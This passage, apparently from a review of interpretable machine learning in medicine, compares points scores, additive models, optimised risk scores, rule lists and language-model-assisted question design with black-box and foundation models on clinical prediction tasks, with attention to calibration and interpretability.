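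A points score is simpler still. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) lists the risk for each total, from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six. A panel of experts chose the points.

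A points score gives patients with the same total the same risk, even if their findings differ. If each finding in the invented model counted for one point, a patient over 75 with fibrillation and a patient over 75 with high blood pressure would both have two points, although their risks are 20% and 9% respectively.

### Whether findings interact depends on the scale

A model may not need terms for combinations of risk factors, so this is worth checking before adding them. When risk is measured in percentage points, age and fibrillation seem to reinforce each other, since an older patient with fibrillation has a risk 8 points higher than the two separate effects would give.

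On the log-odds scale, the same patient starts at −3.89, age adds 1.14 and fibrillation adds 1.45. The total is −1.30, or a risk of 21.4%. This is close enough to 20% that a logistic regression would gain little from an interaction term for age and fibrillation.

With high blood pressure, changing the scale reverses the pattern:

| Other findings | Risk without and with high blood pressure | Points added | Odds multiplied by |
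|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2%, 4% | 2 | 2.04 |
| Over 75 | 6%, 9% | 3 | 1.55 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 8%, 11% | 3 | 1.42 |
| Both | 20%, 26% | 6 | 1.41 |

High blood pressure adds the most percentage points of risk in patients who have both other findings, even though it raises the odds by the smallest factor in those patients. A claim that two risk factors interact is therefore incomplete unless the scale is specified. Percentage points are more useful to a doctor, because 6 extra cases per 100 patients is a larger problem than 2. A developer can choose whichever scale needs fewer interaction terms.

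### A curve for each measurement

A generalised additive model adds up effects like a logistic regression, but replaces the straight lines with curves. With some pair terms, the formula is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that gives one measurement's contribution at every value. Each *f*ᵢⱼ is a grid of contributions for two measurements together, which a reader can view as a heat map. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

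Statisticians have used additive models since the 1980s, often with smooth curves called splines. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft, builds the curves from small decision trees instead. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Start with every curve flat at zero, so that every patient has the average risk.
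2. Fit a very small tree to the model's current errors, using only one measurement, such as age.
3. Shrink the tree's output to a small fraction and add it to the age curve.
4. Recalculate the errors and do the same for the next measurement. After the last one, return to the first, and continue for many rounds.
5. Add up all the trees for each measurement and store the result as a lookup table.

Each of these trees uses a single measurement, unlike the trees in an ordinary boosted ensemble, so thousands of trees that use age add up to one curve.

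The small steps matter when measurements are correlated. If haemoglobin and haematocrit carry the same information and the steps are large, the model assigns nearly all of their shared effect to the one it fits first. With tiny steps, it alternates between them and assigns each a similar share. This division is fairer, but each curve then shows only part of the effect of anaemia.

The software no longer cycles through the measurements so strictly. Since February 2024, the default has included "greedy" steps, which favour the measurements that reduce the error most, according to *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, a page of InterpretML's official documentation. These steps can improve accuracy but may also change the curves, so two developers with the same data and different versions of the software could show doctors different curves.

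The algorithm adds the pair terms last. In a tutorial, Caruana (2020) explains that it first freezes the single curves and calculates what they fail to predict. A quick test called FAST then ranks all possible pairs by how well they match these remaining errors. The developer decides how many of the top pairs to keep, and the algorithm fits them by the same round-robin boosting.

To explain one patient's prediction, the software looks up the contributions and sorts them by size. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations exact. If the model has no pair terms and each curve averages zero over the patients used as the baseline, the contributions are also the marginal SHAP values on the log-odds scale, so those values don't need to be estimated separately.

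### The model that made asthma look protective

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients because of what they had learned from another model.

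That model consisted of if-then rules, and one rule assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

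The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they could not see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the coefficient and change it.

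Two decades later, Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to one of its datasets with an additive model. The dataset had 46 items of information on each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. With ten pair terms, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs, the model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, so using readable curves did not reduce accuracy here.

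In the new model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project's researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

Other curves showed how the hospitals had recorded their data. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a value between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 for any value they considered normal. The curve between 40 and 120 is therefore not based on any data, and if a hospital entered real heart rates, the curve would make arbitrary contributions to most patients' risk scores.

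The age curve is flat up to 50, at −0.27, and reaches 0.35 at 86. The difference of 0.62 means the odds of death are about 1.9 times as high at 86 as at 50, if nothing else changes. The curve also has small jumps at about 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out that the jumps were artefacts. A doctor can recognise the asthma pattern as dangerous because it contradicts medical knowledge, but nobody has comparable knowledge for judging the jump at 67.

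### What editing a curve does

Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so setting one to zero does not shift the baseline for the others.

Neither repair comes from the data. A value of zero means asthma makes no difference, which is still wrong for a patient who may be sent home. A positive value has to come from an expert's judgement, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment. The edited model would probably also score slightly worse when tested on the same records, because patients with asthma died less often in them. The AUC measures how well a model predicts deaths under the care patients received, but the hospital needs to know what would happen if it sent them home.

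The timing of the expert's change also matters. If developers delete asthma from the data and retrain, the model could attribute its effect to related items such as wheezing, which would make the pattern harder to see. Similarly, InterpretML recommends correcting a curve's direction after training, because if the developer fixes it in advance, the algorithm may compensate through a correlated measurement. Correcting the asthma curve changes only that curve, so developers would need to separately correct any pair term that includes asthma.

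The method extends to much larger models, though these are harder to read. Caruana and colleagues also used it to predict hospital readmission within 30 days from 3,956 items per patient, with a model of 4,456 terms. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the number of inpatient stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they tripled the odds of readmission. These counts overlap so much that their individual contributions mean little, but a doctor can easily see that frequent stays were the main reason for the high predicted risk.

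### Choosing points by optimisation

Many developers of points scores fit a logistic regression, keep a few variables and round the coefficients. Rounding can distort the predicted risk, as the invented model shows. Its additive log-odds version, from the previous section, starts at about −3.78 and adds 1.03 for age, 1.29 for fibrillation and 0.46 for high blood pressure. Rounding these values to −4, 1, 1 and 0 removes blood pressure from the score and gives the patient with all three findings a total of −2, which is a risk of 12% instead of 26%.

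Ustun and Rudin search for the best whole numbers directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

average log loss + *C*₀ × number of variables used,

where every point value must be a whole number within a set range, such as −5 to 5. A developer can also set a firm limit on the number of variables. The constant *C*₀ is then tiny, so the method finds the best score within the limit.

For the invented model, the best choice is a starting score of −4 with one point added for each finding. The patient with all three now gets a score of −1, or a risk of 27%. Averaged over the eight types, the log loss is 0.317, compared with 0.333 after rounding and 0.312 for the table's own risks. The simple model still loses some accuracy, giving a patient with age and fibrillation a risk of 12% instead of 20%.

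A person could check every possible score by hand for three findings, but choosing six of 87 variables and giving each a nonzero whole-number value from −5 to 5 allows about 500 trillion scores. To avoid trying them all, RiskSLIM builds a simpler surface that never rises above the true loss. The surface is made of flat planes that touch the loss at scores the algorithm has already tried, and its lowest point sets a lower limit on the loss of any score. The algorithm uses such limits to discard whole groups of scores. If the limit for all remaining scores reaches the loss of the best score found, that score is proved to be the best on the training data.

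Ustun and Rudin tested this on six datasets, with at most five variables and 20 minutes per dataset. The algorithm completed the proof for two of them. One was a set of 961 mammograms, where the optimised score's predictions differed from the observed cancer rates by 5.0 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 to 16.2 points for three rounding methods. All four methods had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.85, so a developer who checked only the AUC would not have noticed that rounding made the predicted risks less accurate.

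### A seizure score for intensive care

Doctors use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to look for seizures that have no visible signs. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) used RiskSLIM to predict these seizures from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals. About one recording in eight contained a seizure. The researchers limited the score to at most six variables and named it 2HELPS2B.

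The score gives two points for brief rhythmic discharges, short bursts that resemble a seizure. It gives one point for each of the following:

- an earlier seizure;
- isolated epileptic discharges;
- certain repeating patterns that affect one side of the brain, or both sides independently;
- any repeating pattern faster than two per second;
- fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern.

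The log-odds of a seizure are the total minus 3, so each point multiplies the odds by 2.7. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, later tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres:

| Total points | Predicted risk | Observed in the original data | Observed in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
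| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The score performed almost as well in new patients (AUC 0.804) as in the original data (0.819). Its one persistent error is for patients who scored two points, whose predicted risk was 27% but whose observed risk was 34% in both groups. Because the points are whole numbers, the score can predict only certain fixed risks, which may not match the real ones. A hospital could correct the error by printing 34% on the card instead.

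The score also helps staff decide how long to keep recording. Among patients with no points in the first hour, only 3.1% had a seizure within 72 hours, so Struck and colleagues consider one hour enough for them. They recommend 12 hours for patients with one point and at least 24 for those with two or more.

The doctors later asked for a version that was quicker to use, with at most four variables and limits on how many EEG patterns someone would have to check. RiskSLIM found a score with an AUC of 0.801, while the best rounding method that met the same conditions reached about 0.75. Ustun and Rudin point out that someone who had only the rounded scores could have blamed the doctors' conditions for the poor result. RiskSLIM prevents this mistake by proving that its score is optimal under those conditions. With this proof, the doctors could also see that a fifth variable would raise the AUC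 to 0.816 but lengthen the bedside check, and they decided against adding it.

Although anyone can add up a 2HELPS2B score, only a trained specialist can identify most of the patterns it counts. Guo (2026) addresses that earlier step in his dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Medical Applications*, which includes a model that interprets intensive-care EEGs by case-based reasoning, comparing a new recording with known examples. He reports that it performs as well as experts, and doctors can inspect its reasoning.

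### Learning a list of rules

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the patient gives the risk. It is a decision tree in which every question has at least one branch that ends immediately. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), Letham, Rudin and colleagues developed a way to learn such lists because ordinary tree algorithms are greedy, meaning that they pick the best question at each branch without revising earlier ones. A bad first question can spoil the whole tree, and small changes in the data can produce a completely different one.

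Bayesian Rule Lists first collects every condition, or pair of conditions, that applies to enough patients. It then searches for a good selection and order of these to form a list of rules. It gives each possible list a probability based on how well the list fits the outcomes and how short it is. The algorithm starts from a random list and repeatedly tries adding, removing or moving a rule. It tends to accept changes that make the list more probable, but sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, to avoid getting stuck. After tens of thousands of tries, it selects the most probable list of typical length.

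Letham and colleagues used insurance records of 12,586 Americans with atrial fibrillation, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. There were over 4,000 possible drugs and conditions, which gave about 2,200 candidate rules. This is one of the resulting lists:

| Rule | One-year stroke risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| If paralysed on one side and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
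| Otherwise, if cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Otherwise, if earlier mini-stroke | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Otherwise, if narrowed carotid artery without a stroke | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Otherwise, if altered consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| Otherwise, if 70 or younger | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Otherwise | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The risk in each row is (strokes + 1)/(patients + 2), counting only patients who matched no earlier rule. If 20 of 100 such patients had a stroke, the list would show 21/102, or 20.6%. Adding 1 and 2 keeps a rule with few patients from showing a risk of exactly 0% or 100%.

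The word "otherwise", which is easy to overlook, means that the 4.6% applies only to people aged 70 or younger who have none of the conditions above. The list also cannot add up the risks from several factors, as a points score would. A patient with an earlier mini-stroke gets 23.8% with or without a narrowed carotid artery, and a patient with a cerebrovascular disorder gets 47.8% whether they are 50 or 90.

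The lists had an average AUC of 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂ and 0.704 for two standard tree algorithms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CHADS₂, because only the lists were trained on patients from the same database. The lists' top risk estimates also look suspiciously high next to CHADS₂'s maximum of 18.2%. Insurance records may be part of the reason, since a code for an old stroke can reappear at a later visit and look like a new stroke.

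The algorithm also visits thousands of other plausible lists. Averaging the predictions of all of them raised the AUC to 0.775, about the same as that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. But nobody can read thousands of lists, so the averaged model loses the readability that is the reason for using a rule list.

### Doctors and a language model choose the questions

All these methods need a table of variables, but much of what doctors know about a patient is only in written notes. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents HACHI, a system that uses a language model to turn notes into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. A logistic regression then adds up the answers. HACHI alternates between automatic search and human review.

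In the search, the language model extracts key phrases from every note, and a simple regression finds the phrases most closely linked to the outcome. The language model uses these phrases and its medical knowledge to propose questions, then answers each one for every patient. HACHI tries replacing one question at a time and keeps each replacement that raises the AUC on patients set aside for checking. Doctors and data scientists then examine the questions, their coefficients and the patients whose outcomes the risk model predicted incorrectly. They change the instructions or the data, and the search starts again. Each review took one to two hours.

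The first test was to predict which children with a head injury had a brain injury. The team started with 400 children who did and 400 who did not, from two emergency departments in California, and allowed five questions:

| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn from a scan. Another asked whether the note mentioned a coma score. | Removed children who already had scan results, and reworded the questions to be about the patient |
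| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk. | Required each coefficient's direction to match what the language model expected medically |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 in one department and 0.71 in the other. | Gave the two departments equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUCs were 0.93 and 0.80. | – |

The final model uses loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal walking. Loss of consciousness raises the odds almost fivefold, and normal walking lowers them by a fifth. PECARN, the rule emergency doctors most commonly use, had an AUC of 0.75 on the same notes, though its designers aimed to miss as few injuries as possible rather than to maximise the AUC.

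The AUC was highest in round 1, when the model was least useful. An automatic search would probably have kept the question about brain bleeds, which predicted the outcome so well. The team could recognise the problem because the model consisted of five questions in plain English.

The rule about directions is more debatable, because it removes coefficients that look wrong to a doctor, and these can be warnings. In the pneumonia data, the same rule would have kept out any question that linked asthma to a lower risk, and the researchers might never have learned that treatment was distorting the data.

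The second test was to predict kidney injury after general surgery, using 800 adults who had it and 800 who did not. The first ten questions covered only the patients themselves and gave an AUC of 0.60. The team then told the language model to also consider the type of operation, which raised the AUC to 0.70. More precise definitions and a prompt to consider medication raised it to 0.73. On patients from a later period, the three versions had AUCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so only the second round's improvement held up. Running the search longer did not significantly help, which suggests that the gains came from the team's advice.

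Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors could answer the questions themselves at the bedside, without a language model. That would need testing, because the training answers came from notes, and a note may leave out a symptom that a doctor would find by asking. The predicted risks would also need to be recalibrated, because half the patients in the kidney study had the outcome by design, whereas Feng and colleagues put the usual rate after surgery at 2% to 25%.

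## Do readable models cost accuracy, and do they stay readable?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin, who helped develop RiskSLIM and Bayesian Rule Lists, gives two main reasons: no explanation can match a black box everywhere, and there is usually a readable model that predicts about as well.

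An explanation that always gave the same output as the black box would itself be a complete model, so the hospital could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that matches the black box's output for only 90% of patients is wrong about that output for the other 10%, and a doctor may not know which patients those are.

An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model makes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model could reproduce the predictions using race even if COMPAS did not use it.

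This argument works best against student models and other imitations that stand in for the whole black box. A statement about a black box can still be exactly true, even if it is incomplete. For example, the model predicts a 26% risk of heart failure for the invented patient, and it would predict 9% without atrial fibrillation.

The claim that a good readable model usually exists can be tested on data. Rudin limits it mainly to tables of meaningful inputs, and gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

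### Why a good readable model often exists

Researchers call the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. In symbols, it is

{*f* in F : L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + ε},

where F is a class of models, L is the loss, *f*\* is the best model in the class and ε is the tolerance. For the invented model, the lowest possible average log loss is 0.312. With a tolerance of 0.01, the optimised points score from the previous section belongs to the set, since its loss is 0.317. The rounded score, at 0.333, does not.

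Chance makes it hard to tell such models apart. In a test on 200 patients, the points score would have a lower loss than the true risks about a quarter of the time. The test would need roughly 1,600 patients for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that noisy outcomes also make complex models generalise poorly, which pushes developers towards simpler model classes where many models do about equally well.

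*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why some of these models should be simple. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within distance δ. If ten non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each contains its own simple model, so the set contains at least ten simple models. A larger set has room for more balls, and so for more simple models.

The argument therefore applies only when outcomes are noisy and a simple model can approximate a complex one. Rudin accepts that many image and language tasks are not noisy, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. In medicine, the second condition is probably harder to meet. Even with a chest X-ray, it is uncertain whether a patient will die within five years, but no short score based on single pixels could approximate a network that uses the X-ray to make the prediction.

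*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states that some networks that classify images by comparing them with known examples are as accurate as ordinary image networks. A doctor can inspect the examples, but not how the network calculated their similarity to a new image. Similarly, HACHI produces a readable regression from clinical notes, but the regression's inputs are an opaque language model's answers to questions about those notes.

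Long, irregular records are a less clear case. RETAIN predicted heart failure much better than a logistic regression on code counts, but not all of the improvement came from reading visits in order. We can't tell from the theory in advance which records need a complex model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests running many different algorithms first. If they all perform about equally well, searching for a readable model is probably worthwhile.

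### Emergency admissions of older people

Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, made such a comparison with British primary-care records from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD). They predicted which people aged 65 or over would have an emergency hospital admission within a year. About 20% did. They trained the models on 570,125 people and tested them on another 63,347.

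The simplest model was a logistic regression fitted with the lasso, which drops weak inputs. The others were a random forest and a temporal graph network, which also uses the order and timing of events. Before the final test, the researchers compared the models by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the development data and checking on the rest:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, final test | Calibration slope | Average calibration error |
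|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso regression | 0.705 | 0.733 | 0.817 | 0.013 |
| Random forest | 0.734 | 0.710 | 0.759 | 0.009 |
| Temporal graph network | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.391 | 0.008 |

The lasso came last in cross-validation but first in the final test. Chance is an unlikely explanation with so many people. The final regression and forest gave extra weight to people who had an admission, and the earlier versions apparently did not. It isn't clear that this caused the reversal. The results suggest that neither complex model had a dependable advantage.

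The calibration results are also mixed. The lasso had the best calibration slope (a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme), but it also had the largest average gap between predicted and observed risks. Aslam and colleagues say doctors could use the lasso without recalibration, but they had already recalibrated all three models before calculating these figures. The models needed recalibration because the extra weighting had raised their predicted risks. With a 20% admission rate, giving both outcomes equal total weight multiplies the odds by about four, which turns a 20% risk into 50%.

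The researchers want to help general practices choose patients for medication reviews. In the final test, about 38 of every 100 people the lasso selected had an emergency admission, averaged over the possible cut-offs, compared with 33 for each of the other models. Identifying five more such patients per 100 selected could matter to a practice with few appointments, if the lasso had a similar lead elsewhere.

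The graph network became less accurate when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's events, so the order contained useful information. Even with the events in their original order, the network was less accurate than the simpler models.

### Transformers and tabular foundation models

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, also found that the order of events added little. They counted how often 388 groups of diagnoses and drugs appeared in each patient's past year and in earlier years. They compared models on eight tasks, such as predicting a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer. When they used each patient's earliest prediction date, models based on these counts had the highest AUC on five tasks, and a language model that summarised records for a text classifier had the highest on the other three. A transformer pretrained on health records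 did not have the highest AUC on any task.

This suggests that a table of counts often keeps most of the useful information in a long record. But the models that used the counts were LightGBM and TabPFN, and a doctor could read neither. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a large network pretrained on artificial tables. It can make predictions for a new dataset without further training.

Tanna and colleagues' comparison included one readable model, logistic regression, and its average AUC was within 0.02 of every foundation model's. Small gaps like this can recur across datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a newer TabPFN had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets. However, logistic regression represents readable models poorly because it doesn't fit curved relationships.

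The best evidence on calibration comes from simulated patients, because nobody knows a real patient's true risk. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three foundation models with a penalised logistic regression in 48 main scenarios. TabPFN-3.5's predictions were about as close to the true risks as the regression's in 44 scenarios, and closer in the other four.

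Those four scenarios had only 200 patients, about six of whom had the outcome. TabPFN's average advantage of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points is noticeable when the average risk is 3%, but six events are too few to justify using either model. In another 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the foundation models were more than one percentage point closer to the truth in 25% to 38% of cases, mostly those with small samples and many inputs, and were never more than one point further from it.

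Additive models also need enough data to fit their readable curves well. With 200 patients, an additive model had the largest errors, averaging 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for the regression. A hospital with a small dataset may therefore get more accurate predictions from a regression that fits straight lines.

Moving a model to a different population mattered far more than the choice of model. In data from a stroke trial, 80% of the patients used for development died or became dependent, compared with 55% of those used for testing. The regression and foundation models' predictions were wrong by an average of 20 to 22 percentage points. Recalibrating the models with 500 local patients reduced the average error to about 2 points.

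*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. A foundation model helps fit a linear formula for each patient, and that formula makes the prediction. As with Craig and colleagues' local formulas, a doctor can check the sum but can't see why the patient received those coefficients.

### When a small gap changes care

Most of these gaps in AUC are 0.03 or less, but their size alone doesn't settle whether they matter. In the invented model, the optimised points score has an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for the table's own risks. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, they select the same patients with either one.

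With a 15% threshold, the table also selects patients over 75 with fibrillation, whose risk is 20%. The score gives them a risk of 12%, so this group, one patient in eight, misses out on treatment. They include 20 of the 86 patients per 800 who would develop heart failure. A logistic regression with unrounded coefficients gives them a risk of 18.9% and selects them, so the loss comes from the whole-number points, not from readability in general.

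*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a general problem in which models with nearly the same accuracy can give conflicting predictions for the same person, especially near a decision threshold. A developer who replaces a black box with a readable model should therefore compare AUCs and also check which patients' treatment would change.

Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Either rule would work better if "accuracy" included calibration and the decisions made at the thresholds doctors use.

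### Equally accurate models with different curves

The existence of many good models helps developers find a readable one, but it also means that its curves may not be the only reasonable ones. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are how far a patient's haemoglobin and haematocrit are below normal, in standard deviations, and that the two are nearly always equal. These additive models then make nearly identical predictions:

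| Contribution to the log-odds | Both 2 below normal | Haemoglobin 2 below, haematocrit 1 below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8*x*₁ | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.4*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.2*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂ | 1.6 | 2.0 |

A low haematocrit has no effect on the risk in the first model, raises it in the middle one and lowers it in the last. Each formula accurately describes its own model, but a doctor who concluded from the last one that a low haematocrit lowers the risk could still be wrong about the disease. The choice of model also matters in practice for the rare patient whose measurements differ, because the contribution multiplies the odds by anything from 3.3 to 7.4.

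The statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced the term "Rashomon effect", used a similar argument against inferring how nature works from a fitted model. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions, even though both models pass the usual checks. Rudin agrees, and recommends using methods that don't depend on a single model to study causes and the importance of variables.

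A model can also be hard to read simply because it has many terms. The CPRD lasso started with 1,011 inputs and kept 548, far more than a doctor could consider together. Missing ethnicity data was among its most important predictors, perhaps because people whose records lack it use health services differently. Anticoagulants and vitamin D also ranked highly, but no diagnosis was in the top ten. These inputs can improve predictions, but they are as hard to interpret as RETAIN's drug codes.

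### When many rules apply at once

In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) found that even explicit rules can be hard to follow. Their model predicts whether a patient will develop arm lymphoedema, a persistent swelling, after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Its 207 rules have 3.5 conditions each on average and came from an ensemble of 30 neural networks trained on data from 4,177 patients.

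Here, several rules can apply to the same patient, and each adds its confidence to the total for high or low risk, whereas a rule list uses only the first matching rule. The same measurement may appear in several of these rules with different cut-offs. A doctor can read every rule that applies and still not know which findings mattered most.

Their remedy is to group the model's 79 inputs into 29 clinical factors, so that weight and body mass index, for example, become one factor. For each rule that applies, the software multiplies three fractions:

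- the rule's share of the total coverage, where coverage is the number of patients a rule fits;
- the factor's share of the conditions in the rule;
- the share of the applicable rules that include the factor.

A factor's score depends on its highest product. Suppose four rules apply and three mention body mass index. If one of those three has half the total coverage and four conditions, one of which is body mass index, its product is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.094. Like an attention weight, the score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the factor raised or lowered the risk.

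The researchers showed 29 people the results for four patient profiles. On a five-point scale for interpretability, the raw rules averaged 2.06, a radar chart of the factors 3.45 and a list 3.85. People with and without AI expertise gave similar ratings. But the study measured opinions, not whether participants understood the predictions correctly, and it didn't separate the effects of the grouping, the scores and the display.

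The scores also made the explanation less faithful. Umbrico and colleagues replaced up to ten of each patient's highest-ranked inputs with other patients' values and measured how far the model's score for its original prediction fell. The average fall was 0.259 for their method, 0.299 for counting how often each input appeared in the applicable rules, and 0.378 for SHAP. A random ranking gave 0.039. It may therefore be better to keep the 29 factors and rank them by counts. Although the model was made of readable rules, it still needed a further explanation, and SHAP, which ignores the rules' structure, identified the influential inputs best.

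### A test for readability

A model clearly isn't interpretable just because it is a regression or a set of rules. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test that a developer could carry out and a regulator could check. The developer divides the model into parts and annotates each with a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim. Further annotations explain how the parts combine, until one annotation covers the whole model. The explanation must also serve its purpose and be understandable to a particular audience.

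A regression with 10,000 inputs shows why both kinds of annotation are necessary. Each coefficient is easy to describe, but "add up all 10,000 effects" would give most readers no useful picture of the whole. The model might pass the test if its inputs fell into meaningful groups. A dense neural network usually fails earlier, because it has no obvious parts to annotate. Even a small one with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ subsets of connections that could be considered as parts. A model that fails the test may still be explainable, but nobody has yet shown how.

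Grouping suits additive models particularly well, because a group's contribution is exactly the sum of its members' contributions. It can also hide unimportant differences between models. For example, all three blood-test formulas above would show "anaemia: 1.6" for a patient with both measurements 2 below normal. The lasso's 548 terms could also be grouped, though someone would have to decide which group each prescription belongs in.

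Merry and colleagues applied their test to PREDICT, a pair of equations, one for each sex, that about a third of New Zealand's primary-care practices use to estimate five-year cardiovascular risk. The equations come from 401,752 patients and use 12 predictors and three interactions:

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η).

S₀ is the chance that a patient with average measurements and no added risk factors avoids a cardiovascular event for five years, and η is the sum of the patient's effects. For women, S₀ is 0.9832, so the starting risk is 1.7%. Current smoking multiplies exp(η) by 1.86 and atrial fibrillation by 2.44. A woman with both, but otherwise at the starting values, has a risk of 1 − 0.9832^(1.86 × 2.44), or 7.4%.

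The explanation has 12 annotations for the predictors, four for groups such as biomarkers and treatments, and one for the whole equation. Some add information that a doctor couldn't get from the coefficients alone. For example, taking blood-pressure medication raises a woman's estimated hazard by 40% at average blood pressure. The annotation attributes this to doctors prescribing the drugs to people already at higher risk and warns against concluding that the drugs cause harm.

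One annotation wrongly puts the added risk for former smokers at 15% to 25%. The evidence below it gives hazard ratios of 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, an increase of only 8% to 9%. Merry and colleagues drafted the annotations with generative AI and checked them by hand, but missed this error. By their own criterion, the published explanation fails until someone corrects that sentence. The format made the mistake easy to find because the claim and its evidence appear together. The annotations are for researchers who know predictive models, so a version for doctors or patients would need its own test.

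## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

An explanation can be correct and easy to read and still not improve any decision. Researchers who test explanations on clinicians measure several different things:

- preference, or which explanation clinicians like best;
- trust, or how far they say they believe the model;
- stated understanding, or how well they think they follow it;
- acceptance, or how often they do what the model advises;
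- accuracy, or how often their decisions are right;
- patient outcomes, such as deaths or complications.

Clinicians' preference, trust, stated understanding and acceptance can all rise while their decisions stay the same or get worse. A doctor who likes and believes an explanation of a wrong prediction is more likely to act on that prediction.

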